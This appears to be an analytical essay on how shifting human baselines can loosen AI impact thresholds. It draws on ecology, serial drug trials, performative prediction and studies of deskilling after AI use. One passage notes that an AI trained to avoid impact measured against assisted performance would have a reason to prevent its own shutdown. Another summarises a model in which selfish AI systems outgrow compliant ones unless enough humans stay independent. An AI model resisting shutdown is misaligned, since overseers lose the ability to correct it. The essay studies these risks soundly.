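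Soga and Gaston, in *Shifting baseline syndrome* (2018), collected similar findings from Indonesia, Tanzania, Bolivia and Alaska. Most of the evidence still came from fisheries, and they knew of no quantitative analysis of how the syndrome affects conservation policy. Their systematic review, *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2024), covered 73 studies containing 77 measures of what people perceived. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 measures, which is 71% of the total and 86% of those with a clear direction. Younger people had the higher baseline in 9, and 13 were unclear.

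This count leaves out how large the differences were and how many people each study covered. The studies scored an average of only 2.0 out of 5 for quality. All compared age groups at a single point in time, so they cannot show that a population's baseline fell over the years. Most also lacked the historical data needed to check older people's memories. Soga and Gaston doubt that false memories had a strong effect, because almost all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating.

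Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, could make that check for ten species of British bird. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) describes the results. For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older participants were more likely to know how the species was declining and more likely to support protecting it. A few participants showed personal amnesia, meaning they knew how common the birds were now but remembered no change.

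The evidence is weaker for people who manage nature professionally. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021) asked managers of British nature reserves about the current, maximum and target numbers of six bird species. The managers' length of experience had no significant effect on their answers. A larger sample might have revealed an effect, but the differences were so small that they would hardly matter in practice.

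The officials who would set an impact threshold for an AI are probably more like reserve managers than like fishers or the general public. If they have good figures, they may know the past well enough, but their baseline could still move, depending on what the rules require them to compare.

### When the yardstick is human behaviour

In Pauly's account, the fish stock is separate from the standard people use to judge it. As the stock shrinks, so does people's idea of a normal stock. A reliable count from 1950 would correct that idea without restoring the stock. When people judge the impact of AI against human behaviour, the behaviour itself is the standard, so the standard can change even if everyone remembers the past perfectly.

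Suppose the city that licensed the navigation assistant has complete records. Drivers without the assistant needed 40 minutes to cross town in the first year and need 46 in the tenth. If the licence uses a rolling baseline, re-estimated from current behaviour at each review, the assistant now has to match 46 minutes. It could send drivers on a 45-minute route that would have failed the test in the first year. The test has become easier even though everyone on the council still knows the first-year figure, and more accurate records wouldn't change this because current drivers do take 46 minutes.

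In conservation, too, historical records sometimes exist but do not affect the standard. Soga and Gaston describe the Dogger Bank, a shallow area of the North Sea that people were already affecting before the 16th century. Historical records document long declines in its fish, but the planners of a protected area there based their targets only on present-day data. This case is closer to a rolling baseline than the usual examples of forgetting, because the information existed and the planners' method left it out.

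Human practice can also change with the environment. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* describes a Brazilian fishing community where 73% of the older beach-seine fishers (who haul their nets ashore) recognised a certain shark as overexploited, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. As large fish disappeared, the fishers turned to species they had once ignored or used only as bait. If a normal catch were defined by what fishers there now try to catch, the baseline would have moved with the decline.

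The comparison is even closer for studies of what people know. Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, reviewed 84 studies that compared different age groups' knowledge of plants and their uses. If young people know fewer plants than older people do, the people themselves differ, regardless of what has happened to the plants. Similarly, a traveller who has never learned the streets lacks knowledge of something that is still there.

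### Cause, speed and direction

A fishing fleet also helps cause the decline people judge it for, but it does not make anyone forget how large the stock was. The old baseline disappears because people retire and their successors never saw the earlier stock. The navigation assistant can lower the standard itself, because drivers who rely on it lose practice. Its supplier would benefit from this without having intended it.

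Soga and Gaston describe feedback in ecology too. People who accept a degraded environment have less reason to prevent further damage, and that damage lowers the next generation's expectations. They added in 2018 that very little was known about how strong this feedback is. The same caution applies to AI, where other influences also affect the baseline. The city's drivers might take longer because of a new one-way system, or because schools have stopped teaching children to read maps.

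The pace of change can also differ. In the University of Nottingham's *Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, the ecologist Frans Vera describes an environment that changes "almost imperceptibly from generation to generation". People's use of AI can change within a few years, while most people who remember the earlier practice are still at work. This makes the change easier to notice, if someone asks them.

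A place or workplace can quickly lose the people who remember its earlier state. In *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,018 people about a district of Harbin, in north-eastern China, where a new town had replaced a mainly rural one, and compared their answers with official data on green space, water quality and the number of fish species in the river. Most respondents judged the changes correctly. Those who had known the district longer knew more about it, but their age made no significant difference. By analogy, a radiology department with high staff turnover could lose its first-hand knowledge of reading scans without AI in a few years, even if the new recruits were as old as the people they replaced.

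Changes in human behaviour are harder to judge as good or bad than changes in a fish stock. Pauly's syndrome concerns depletion, and ecologists usually agree that fewer fish are worse than more. They also recognise the opposite case, "lifting baselines", where people get used to an improved environment. Soga and Gaston found few signs of it in their 2024 review, but could not tell whether it is rare or researchers have seldom looked for it.

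Improvement may be common with AI, and it can make a baseline stricter, as with the drivers who use automatic braking. Other changes are not clearly losses or gains. If travellers can no longer read a paper map but always arrive on time, one person may see a lost skill and another may see one less chore. An ecologist who finds that a stock has halved can usually call this a decline without first settling whether the change is a loss or a gain.

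### What carries over from ecology

The most useful lesson is to start measuring early. Soga and Gaston report that most European schemes for monitoring biodiversity began late in the 20th century, when human pressures had already passed half their present level. A hospital that buys an AI tool and waits five years to test its radiologists without it would have the same problem, because its first measurement would already include any effect of those five years.

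Ecologists can sometimes recover a missing baseline from physical traces. *Overcoming Shifting Baselines* (2025) reports that, although good historical records were lacking, such traces showed that New Zealand snapper once relied more on low-salinity estuaries as nurseries. Human skill leaves fewer traces. A hospital could work out how many tumours its radiologists used to find if it had kept the old scans and reports and knew which patients turned out to have cancer. A city that never timed its drivers would have to rely mostly on their memories. A researcher on the study by Papworth and colleagues warned in Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge from one generation* (2009) that such memories can become distorted over time, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring.

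The measurements also have to be comparable over time. Most evidence for the syndrome comes from comparing young and old people at a single point in time, and this method would be especially misleading for skills. Young radiologists may find fewer tumours than experienced ones simply because they are still learning. To find out whether AI has changed unaided performance, the hospital would need to test radiologists before the tool arrived, then test others at the same career stage on similar scans several years later.

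Ecology also shows why each new result should be compared with the earliest one as well as the latest. According to the official figures that Gao and colleagues used, the river at Harbin had 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 56 in 1990, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. The 2020 count is 30 higher than the count in 2000 but still 15 lower than the one in the 1970s. Someone who looked only at the last two figures would conclude that the river was in better condition than ever.

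The earliest record is not necessarily the right standard, though. Soga and Gaston point out that even ecology has no single "correct" baseline. A record of human behaviour from before the AI arrived shows how people managed without its influence, but it does not establish that they managed well. Where people have since improved, the record would set a lower standard than their current behaviour does.

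The remedies for forgetting are less useful. Soga and Gaston recommend teaching people about past environments, for example in schools and museums, although they note that the effects of providing information are often limited and short-lived. Teaching the city council about the old 40-minute trips would not change a rolling baseline of 46 minutes. If the licence set a fixed-date baseline, tied to behaviour in a named year, the 40 minutes would still apply even if the whole council forgot them.

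Restoration may work better for skills than for memories of nature. Ecologists who restore a wetland hope that visitors will then expect more of other wetlands. Drivers who practised finding their way without the assistant might recover part of the skill that the city measures. Their unaided trips would then become shorter, which would make even a rolling baseline stricter.

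## How a moving baseline loosens an impact threshold

An impact threshold can loosen without anyone rewriting it, as happened with the city's rolling baseline of 46 minutes. The process is a ratchet if every review loosens the threshold. This can happen because people lose an ability, the typical impact of human action rises, or small permitted losses add up. The city's figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

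### Lost ability

Suppose travellers without the assistant reach 90 of every 100 destinations and get lost or give up on the other 10. The licence allows the assistant to lower the number they reach by at most 2, so it passes if they reach at least 88 with it. Ten years later, travellers are out of practice and reach only 70 on their own. The licence uses a rolling baseline, so the city measures unaided travellers again and the floor drops to 68. An assistant that gets people to 75 destinations now passes by 7, even though it would have missed the original floor by 13.

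A stricter threshold hardly helps. If the city allowed no loss at all, the floor would still fall by 20, from 90 to 70.

Even with a lower floor, people are well served as long as the assistant works and still gets them to 95 destinations. The lower floor harms them when the supplier releases a cheaper, worse version, or a rival applies for a licence with one, because that version can now pass a test it should have failed.

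This decline does not show up in results measured with the assistant on. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, therefore propose testing people regularly with the AI off. They define the drift rate as the change in unaided performance between two tests divided by the time between them. Here, unaided performance fell by 20 destinations over ten years, so the drift rate is −2 destinations a year. Their rule is to improve assisted performance only while the drift rate stays at or above zero.

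They also define an index of how much people gain by working with an AI. It is the joint result of the person and the AI minus the better of their separate results, divided by that better result. Suppose travellers reach 95 destinations with the assistant, and the assistant could direct a driverless car to 80. At first, travellers reach 90 on their own, so the index is 5/90, or about 6%. Once they can reach only 70 on their own, the better separate result is the AI's 80. The index then more than triples to 15/80, or about 19%, although travellers with the assistant still reach 95 destinations.

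Di Santi and Florida warn against reading this index without the drift rate. Their results come from a computer simulation in which they chose how fast skills decay. The simulation can test whether the measures distinguish between kinds of reliance, but it isn't evidence of how fast real people lose skills.

### Rising typical impact

A threshold can also loosen when nobody has lost any ability. Suppose the rules limit an AI to a multiple c of the typical human impact, m. As with the quantilizer's trading data, the AI's actions become part of what people typically do. If a share a of human action goes through an AI acting at its limit, and the rest still has an impact of m, the new average is:

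(1 − a) · m + a · c · m = m · (1 + a(c − 1))

Suppose a driver who chooses their own route delays other road users by 2 minutes per trip, and the city lets the assistant cause 1.5 times as much delay (c = 1.5), or 3 minutes. If 40% of trips follow the assistant (a = 0.4) and each causes the full 3 minutes, the average rises to 2.4 minutes. At the next review, the city sets the limit at 1.5 times the new average, or 3.6 minutes. The average grows by a factor of 1.2 per review, so after ten reviews it is about 12.4 minutes, 6.2 times the original, and the limit is about 18.6 minutes.

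This calculation makes the strong assumption that the other 60% of drivers move up to the latest average before each review, which they must do for the average to keep growing by a fifth. They might do so if people stop frowning on cutting through residential streets, or if considerate drivers get tired of arriving last. But if they go on causing 2 minutes of delay, the average rises by less each time and levels off at 3 minutes.

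| Reviews | Average delay if other drivers match the latest average | Average delay if other drivers keep their old habits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| 1 | 2.4 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 2 | 2.9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| 5 | 5.0 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 10 | 12.4 minutes | 3.0 minutes |

Steady human drivers can keep the average from growing without limit only if there are enough of them. The average levels off if a × c is less than 1, which for c = 1.5 means that the assistant directs less than two-thirds of all trips. At or above that share, the average grows without limit even if the remaining drivers never change.

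The choice of statistic also matters. If the city used the median trip instead of the average, and unaided drivers kept their habits, the baseline would not move with 40% of trips assisted. With more than half assisted, the median trip would be an assisted one, and the limit would rise by half at every review.

Setting c = 1 prevents the threshold from loosening in this way. The assistant may cause no more delay than the average, so it cannot raise the average, and the growth factor is exactly 1. If it causes less than the average, the standard tightens. An assistant at 0.9 times the average, on 40% of trips, would lower the average by about a third over ten reviews if other drivers followed. A supplier who foresaw this would have a reason to let its assistant cause as much delay as the standard allows every year.

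A limit of c = 1 leaves other gaps. It applies to each trip, so total delay can still grow if the assistant encourages people to travel more. Preventing that requires a cap on total change. The limit also doesn't stop people from losing ability, which lowers the baseline even if the assistant never exceeds any limit.

### Repeated small losses

The city might stop testing unaided travellers and compare each version of the assistant with the one it replaces. Suppose it accepts a new version that gets people to up to 2% fewer destinations than the last, perhaps because the new one is cheaper to run. If ten versions in a row each lose the full 2%, the tenth achieves 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of what the original did. Travellers who once reached 95 destinations now reach about 78, though no single comparison showed a loss of more than 2%. After 35 such versions, they would reach fewer than half as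 many as at the start.

In this case, the threshold loosens even if travellers' own skills and habits stay the same. The stepwise inaction baseline has a similar weakness, because each change becomes part of the baseline as soon as the agent makes it.

Medicine has a well-documented parallel. When a drug is known to prevent deaths or serious illness, researchers generally consider it unethical to give trial patients a placebo, so they compare a new drug with the existing one, called the active comparator. In a non-inferiority trial, the new drug passes if researchers can be reasonably sure it is not worse by more than a set margin. Accepting a slightly weaker drug can make sense if it is safer or easier to take.

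The danger comes from a chain of such trials, in which each new drug might be slightly worse than the one before, until a drug that does nothing, or does harm, passes as effective. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) describe this problem, which researchers call biocreep, in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on trials of migraine drugs, explains why biocreep can go unnoticed. If one trial compares drug B with drug A, and the next compares drug C with drug B, neither checks how much of drug A's original advantage over placebo is left.

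### How often biocreep occurs

Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of 11 trials. The first compared a drug with placebo, and patients on placebo had events such as deaths at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, in which each new drug had to keep at least half the effect of the drug it was compared with. They ran 1,000 series for each combination of assumptions. They counted a drug as ineffective if the rate on placebo was at most 1.1 times the rate on the drug, and as harmful if patients did better on placebo.

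The results depended mainly on whether a drug's effect stayed the same from one trial to the next (the constancy assumption). The table gives the worst results among the settings tested.

| The comparator's effect | Series that approved an ineffective drug | Series that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | up to 6.0% | up to 1.0% |
| Varies at random | up to 13.3% | up to 3.1% |
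| Declines steadily | up to 16.3% | up to 4.9% |
| Declines steadily, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about its size | up to 48% | up to 36% |

In many settings with a constant effect, no series approved an ineffective drug. The steady decline represented patients no longer volunteering for trials once they had found a drug that works, so that the share of participants who can benefit falls from 95% to 45%. Larger trials gave less protection against approving an ineffective drug under this decline than when the effect was constant.

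These figures assume that new drugs always come from the same pool. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried letting the pool follow the current standard, so that new drugs were on average slightly weaker than the treatment in use at the time. In one such setting, 23% of series approved an ineffective drug even though the analysis handled uncertainty correctly. This resembles the drivers who move up to the latest average, because in both cases a slip in the standard also changes what comes next.

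Biocreep tended to appear late. In one closely examined setting, the first ineffective drug typically passed in the ninth trial. The series that accepted an ineffective drug had also started with a larger overestimate of the first drug's effect, which made every later test easier to pass. A city that let new versions lose half of the assistant's measured benefit would have the same problem if it overestimated that benefit in the first year.

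The simulations also suggest that the drop to 82% is a worst case, because it assumes that every version is worse than the last by the full allowance. In the setting with constant effects that Everson-Stewart and Emerson describe in detail, the standard drug got better in some trials and worse in others, and its median effect hardly changed over the series. When the new drugs varied widely in quality, the approved drugs tended to improve over time.

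Biocreep looks more common under a stricter definition of harm. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) counts a new drug as harmful if it keeps too little of the comparator's effect, even if it is still better than nothing. This definition fits antibiotics for pneumonia, where a much weaker drug would put patients at risk. The study concludes that the risk of approving such drugs "may be great" even when the comparator's effect is constant. The stricter definition is also closer to the city's concern, since an assistant can be far worse than the original and still better than no help.

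Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins used in 174 real trials. For each trial, they simulated how often a treatment that passed would actually be worse than its comparator, by any amount. Assuming that 69% of all treatments entering such trials were worse, the median was 56%. If only half were worse, an average of 36% of those that passed would be. These figures give the chance of a decline in a single trial, not of a long decline over successive trials.

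The risk also grows when participants don't keep to their assigned groups. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if only 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because switching makes the groups more alike. Travellers in the "assistant off" group who secretly checked the app would have the same effect on the city's comparison.

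A different design can prevent the chain. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* considers how researchers look for the shortest effective course of treatment by testing ever shorter courses, each against the last. If they instead compare all the durations in a single trial, losses in effectiveness cannot build up unnoticed. The city could likewise test old and new versions of the assistant side by side, if it had kept the old ones working.

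Taking a better drug does not weaken a placebo, so in principle the placebo remains a fixed point from which to measure the loss. The city's equivalent of a placebo is travelling without the assistant, and using the assistant can make people worse at that. In the simulations, a declining comparator does damage because regulators wrongly assume that it still works as well as before, whereas a city with a rolling baseline measures the decline correctly and lowers the floor anyway.

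### Rules that change the data they are fitted to

A rolling baseline is fitted to behaviour that it helps to shape. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts are also performative, because drivers respond to them.

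The theory describes a model with settings θ. When people act on the model's predictions, they produce data with the distribution D(θ). The loss ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a piece of data Z. Developers often deal with changing data by retraining, which means choosing the settings that best fit the data produced under the previous ones:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the expected value of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

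A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it already fits the data it produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is measured on the data it produces.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stable and optimal predictions with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the prediction's influence on the coin. If ε is zero, the best θ is μ. Otherwise, the stable θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable θ is 0.25 and the optimal θ is about 0.33. The optimal prediction is further from ½ because a more extreme prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

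Their main theorem gives a condition for repeated retraining to settle down. Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, β is a bound on how fast the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least curvature the loss can have. If ε is less than γ/β, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to a single stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. If ε is larger, retraining may never settle.

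For a baseline that is an average, with squared error as the loss, β and γ are equal. The condition is then met if raising the baseline by one minute raises the next measured average by less than one minute. If other drivers keep their old habits, the next average rises by a × c, or 0.6 minutes, so the baseline stabilises. If they match the latest average, it rises by 1.2 minutes and the baseline keeps rising. With c = 1 and drivers who match the average, it rises by exactly one minute. The assistant then causes no growth itself, but a single bad year, such as one with major roadworks, would permanently raise the limit.

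A baseline can settle without being good. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. In the city, the average delay settles at 3 minutes, 50% more than before the assistant arrived. In this theory, "optimal" refers only to prediction error, so an optimal baseline might describe drivers accurately and still permit more delay than anyone wants.

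*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a large class of learning algorithms converges to stability however the data respond. Over time, the average error of these algorithms comes to match or beat that of the best single choice in hindsight. Resetting a baseline to the latest measurement generally lacks this property. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so retraining jumps between 0 and 1 for ever instead of moving steadily in one direction. Traffic could behave similarly, with a forecast of a jam emptying the road and the next forecast, of a clear road, filling it again.

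In their original theory, Perdomo and colleagues assume that a model produces the same data whenever people use it. This ignores the effect of past use, which matters for lost ability because people's skills depend on the tools they used before. If the city brought back the first year's assistant in the tenth year, drivers would not have the skills they had in the first year.

### A more reliable AI can weaken the baseline

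How well people keep up an ability depends partly on how often they expect to need it. Lo and Zhao's draft *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026) studies this as part of a larger model. In the model, AI systems multiply through deployment, vary through training and compete for computing power, so those that reproduce fastest become most common. Helping humans slows an AI's reproduction, but it can still benefit the AI if humans prioritize helpful systems when restoring AI after a failure.

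An appendix asks whether humans would keep the independent abilities they need to control such systems. People either maintain these abilities, which reduces their number of offspring by a fraction c_H, or rely on AI. With probability p_H per human generation, AI fails, and then only independent people have offspring. For a type of human whose members choose independence with probability f, the long-run growth rate is:

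p_H · log[f(1 − c_H)] + (1 − p_H) · log(1 − c_H · f)

This is highest at f = p_H/c_H, or at f = 1 if the ratio is greater than 1. If independence reduces fitness by 30% and the chance of failure is 12%, natural selection favours a population in which 40% of people are independent. That share falls to 10% if the chance of failure is 3%, and to 1% if it is 0.3%. Natural selection therefore leaves more people dependent on AI when failures are rarer.

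Lo and Zhao assume that humans' power to penalise badly behaved AI is proportional to the share of people who are independent. In their example, more than 40% of people must be independent for compliant systems to outgrow selfish ones, even if humans never misjudge a system. The chance of a failure in each human generation must therefore be above 12%. Reaching that level takes 13 AI generations (cycles of training and deployment) per human generation if 1% of them bring a failure, or 64 if 0.2% do.

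By this reasoning, if the supplier makes the city's assistant more reliable, travellers have less reason to practise finding their own way. Their unaided success falls, and the rolling baseline falls with it, so a real improvement in the product loosens the licence. A traveller deciding whether to practise will think about being stranded in an outage, but hardly about the effect on the city's baseline. Lo and Zhao similarly suggest that keeping control may require institutions that preserve more independence than individuals would choose for their own benefit.

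The model is a weak guide to how large or fast this effect would be. In the model, behaviour is inherited and changes over human generations, whereas drivers can lose practice within a few years. It also assumes that people who rely on AI leave no offspring after a failure. If they still left some, selection in the model would favour even less independence. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not quantitative forecasts.

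### When the standard tightens instead

The threshold can tighten instead if the city uses assisted performance as its baseline. Suppose travellers reach 95 destinations with the current assistant and the permitted loss is still 2, so the floor is 93. If an update raises the result to 98, the next review raises the floor to 96. A rival assistant that gets travellers to 94 destinations now fails, although it would have passed before the update and does better than travellers ever did on their own.

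The city may want this tightening, since it stops suppliers from withdrawing improvements that people have come to rely on. But it also makes the assistant hard to remove. In the first year, switching the assistant off would have reduced the number of destinations travellers reached from 95 to 90, a loss of 5. Once their unaided success has fallen to 70, switching it off means a loss of 25, even if the assistant has not improved. The loss of skill that makes an unaided test easier to pass therefore also makes a shutdown look five times as harmful.

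This could discourage the city from switching the assistant off even when it has good reason to, such as a security flaw. It would also be a reason not to run the tests with the AI off that Di Santi and Florida recommend, because travellers would lose 25 destinations on each test day, which exceeds the threshold. An AI trained to avoid impact relative to this baseline would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

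Assisted performance can also fall. If each new version is slightly worse than the last and the city updates the baseline every time, the floor falls with the baseline.

### What makes a ratchet

A moving baseline becomes a ratchet when three conditions hold together. Reviewers take the baseline from current behaviour or from the latest product. Use of the AI moves that baseline in the direction that loosens the threshold. And nothing moves it back before the next review. The details differ between the routes:

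| Route | The threshold keeps loosening if | It does not if |
|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | People lose skills faster than they regain them, and reviewers measure unaided performance afresh each time | People keep practising, or reviewers keep the original baseline |
| Rising typical impact | The AI causes more impact than average, and either other people follow or a × c is at least 1 | The AI stays at or below the average; if it exceeds it but others keep their habits and a × c is below 1, the loosening levels off |
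| Repeated small losses | Reviewers compare each version only with the last, and most versions are slightly worse | Reviewers compare with the best earlier version, or improvements offset the losses |

The routes can also combine. If travellers' unaided success falls and the city lets each version perform 2% worse than the last, comparing the versions with unaided travellers will not reveal the decline, because the travellers' success is falling too.

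The timing of reviews can create a ratchet even if the AI has no effect on people. Suppose unaided success varies by chance between 88 and 92 from year to year. If the city reviewed the baseline every year, the floor would fall and rise with it. But if the city reviews the baseline only when a supplier asks, suppliers will ask only after a bad year. The floor would then drop to 86 and stay there.

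## Evidence that people's behaviour is changing

A human baseline can loosen a threshold only if people change once they have an AI to use. They might become less able to do a task without it, rely on it more, or change what they produce and regard as normal. Researchers have tested the loss of ability most directly, by letting people use an AI for a while and then seeing how they manage without it.

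### Taking the AI away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such experiments with a total of 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had a chatbot, GPT-5, in a sidebar for the first 12. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a participant who typed "answer?" got a correct reply at once. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying.

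The table gives the results for the three unaided problems at the end of each experiment.

| Task | Participants analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

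The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded participants who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this check without understanding fractions. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the remaining control group may have been better at fractions from the start.

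In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with three easy problems before the chatbot appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions those participants had already seen, and removed it before the test so that both groups were interrupted. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

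The reading experiment had a similar design, with five questions followed by a three-question test. Its 13-point gap suggests that the effect is not limited to arithmetic, although its sample was the smallest of the three.

In each experiment, extra skipped problems account for about half of the AI group's shortfall in problems solved, and wrong answers account for the rest. The effect might last longer if people have forgotten how to subtract fractions, and so have to relearn it, than if they have only given up for the day. Liu and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels like more effort than before. If so, each participant's baseline for effort shifted within 15 minutes.

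The way people used the chatbot also seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The few who said they had not used the chatbot solved 89%. The groups had done about equally well on the screening problems, but participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task to begin with.

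### Losing a skill or never learning it

For a human baseline, dependence means that people do worse without AI than they did before they started using it. A comparison with a control group does not quite establish this, because the control group had just done 11 or 12 fraction problems unaided, and people get better at fractions with practice. The AI group could therefore have done worse than the control group without declining from where it started.

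In the second experiment, participants who had asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the final test than on the screening problems, while the control group, who had worked alone, scored 1 point higher. Those who had asked for answers therefore fell behind the control group. But the final test used different problems from the screening, so the scores do not show whether either group had lost or gained skill.

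Failing to learn a skill also affects the baseline, although more slowly than losing one. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which high school students learned a new mathematical concept. Students with a chatbot that would solve the practice problems for them did better in practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test that everyone took unaided. These students had no earlier skill to lose. If schools and employers trained every newcomer this way, average unaided performance would fall even if nobody forgot anything.

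The same experiment included a chatbot tutor that probed what students knew and helped them fill the gaps instead of giving them answers. Students who had used it did no worse on the unaided test than those who had never had AI. Cash and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence of gains that last after the AI is gone. In one case, people used the AI as a collaborator that gave feedback, and in another, they treated its writing as an example to imitate. AI of this kind could raise the unaided baseline and so tighten a threshold.

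Liu and colleagues did not retest people hours or days later in any of their experiments, so the effect could have worn off by the next morning, or it could build up in people who use a chatbot every day. Liu and colleagues cite André Barcaui's randomised trial with undergraduates as evidence of a more lasting loss after coursework done with AI. But the participants in all these studies were learning or doing set exercises, while an impact threshold would often depend on people with years of experience in their work.

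### Endoscopists in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The usual measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

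In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the tool on for some days and off for others, so doctors who now used AI regularly also did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these with unaided examinations from about three months before the tool arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

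The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the decline could be slight or severe. If the hospital in the earlier example had used a rolling baseline of this kind, the standard for its next system would have dropped by about a fifth in a few months.

The study was observational. Patients examined later were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and symptoms such as bleeding or weight loss, the odds of finding an adenoma in the later group were still 0.69 times those in the earlier group.

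Other explanations remain. A 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, lists trends over time, seasonal variation and other differences between patients. The earlier period was mostly autumn and the later one mostly winter, and there was no comparison group of endoscopists who never received the tool. Workload may also have contributed, since doctors who are in more of a hurry may find fewer adenomas with or without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

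The decline was also limited to some kinds of finding. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), and the number of adenomas in patients who had any also stayed about the same. The endoscopists might have been missing growths only in patients with few or small ones, but the study is too small to settle this.

Even if the AI caused the decline, it is unclear whether the doctors lost skill. They had almost three decades of practice and would have to have lost skill within three months, while still doing about half of their examinations without the AI. They may instead have paid less attention on days when the AI wasn't marking the screen for them. A test without the AI would show the same decline in either case, but attention could recover much sooner than skill if the hospital stopped using the AI.

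### No lasting loss in Norway

A second colonoscopy study points the other way. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp at least 5 mm across, a measure that does not require a laboratory to identify the growth.

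| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

No change between the first and last phases was statistically significant. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept part of their gain, but almost all of it disappears in a model that accounts for differences between individual endoscopists. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the tool to teach endoscopists to find more polyps by themselves, but found no sign of that either.

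This result does not rule out a small loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone were 0.93 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval corresponds to a rate between about 23% and 31%. The Polish figure of 0.69 lies outside the Norwegian interval, but its own interval, from 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps with it, so the studies may differ only by chance.

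If the difference is real, it may come from how the doctors used the tools. In Norway, the AI did not help the experienced endoscopists find more polyps, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians stopped using it altogether and had time to readjust. The studies also used different products and counted different growths. The Norwegian study is stronger in that it followed the same people through all three phases. But it too lacked a comparison group, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

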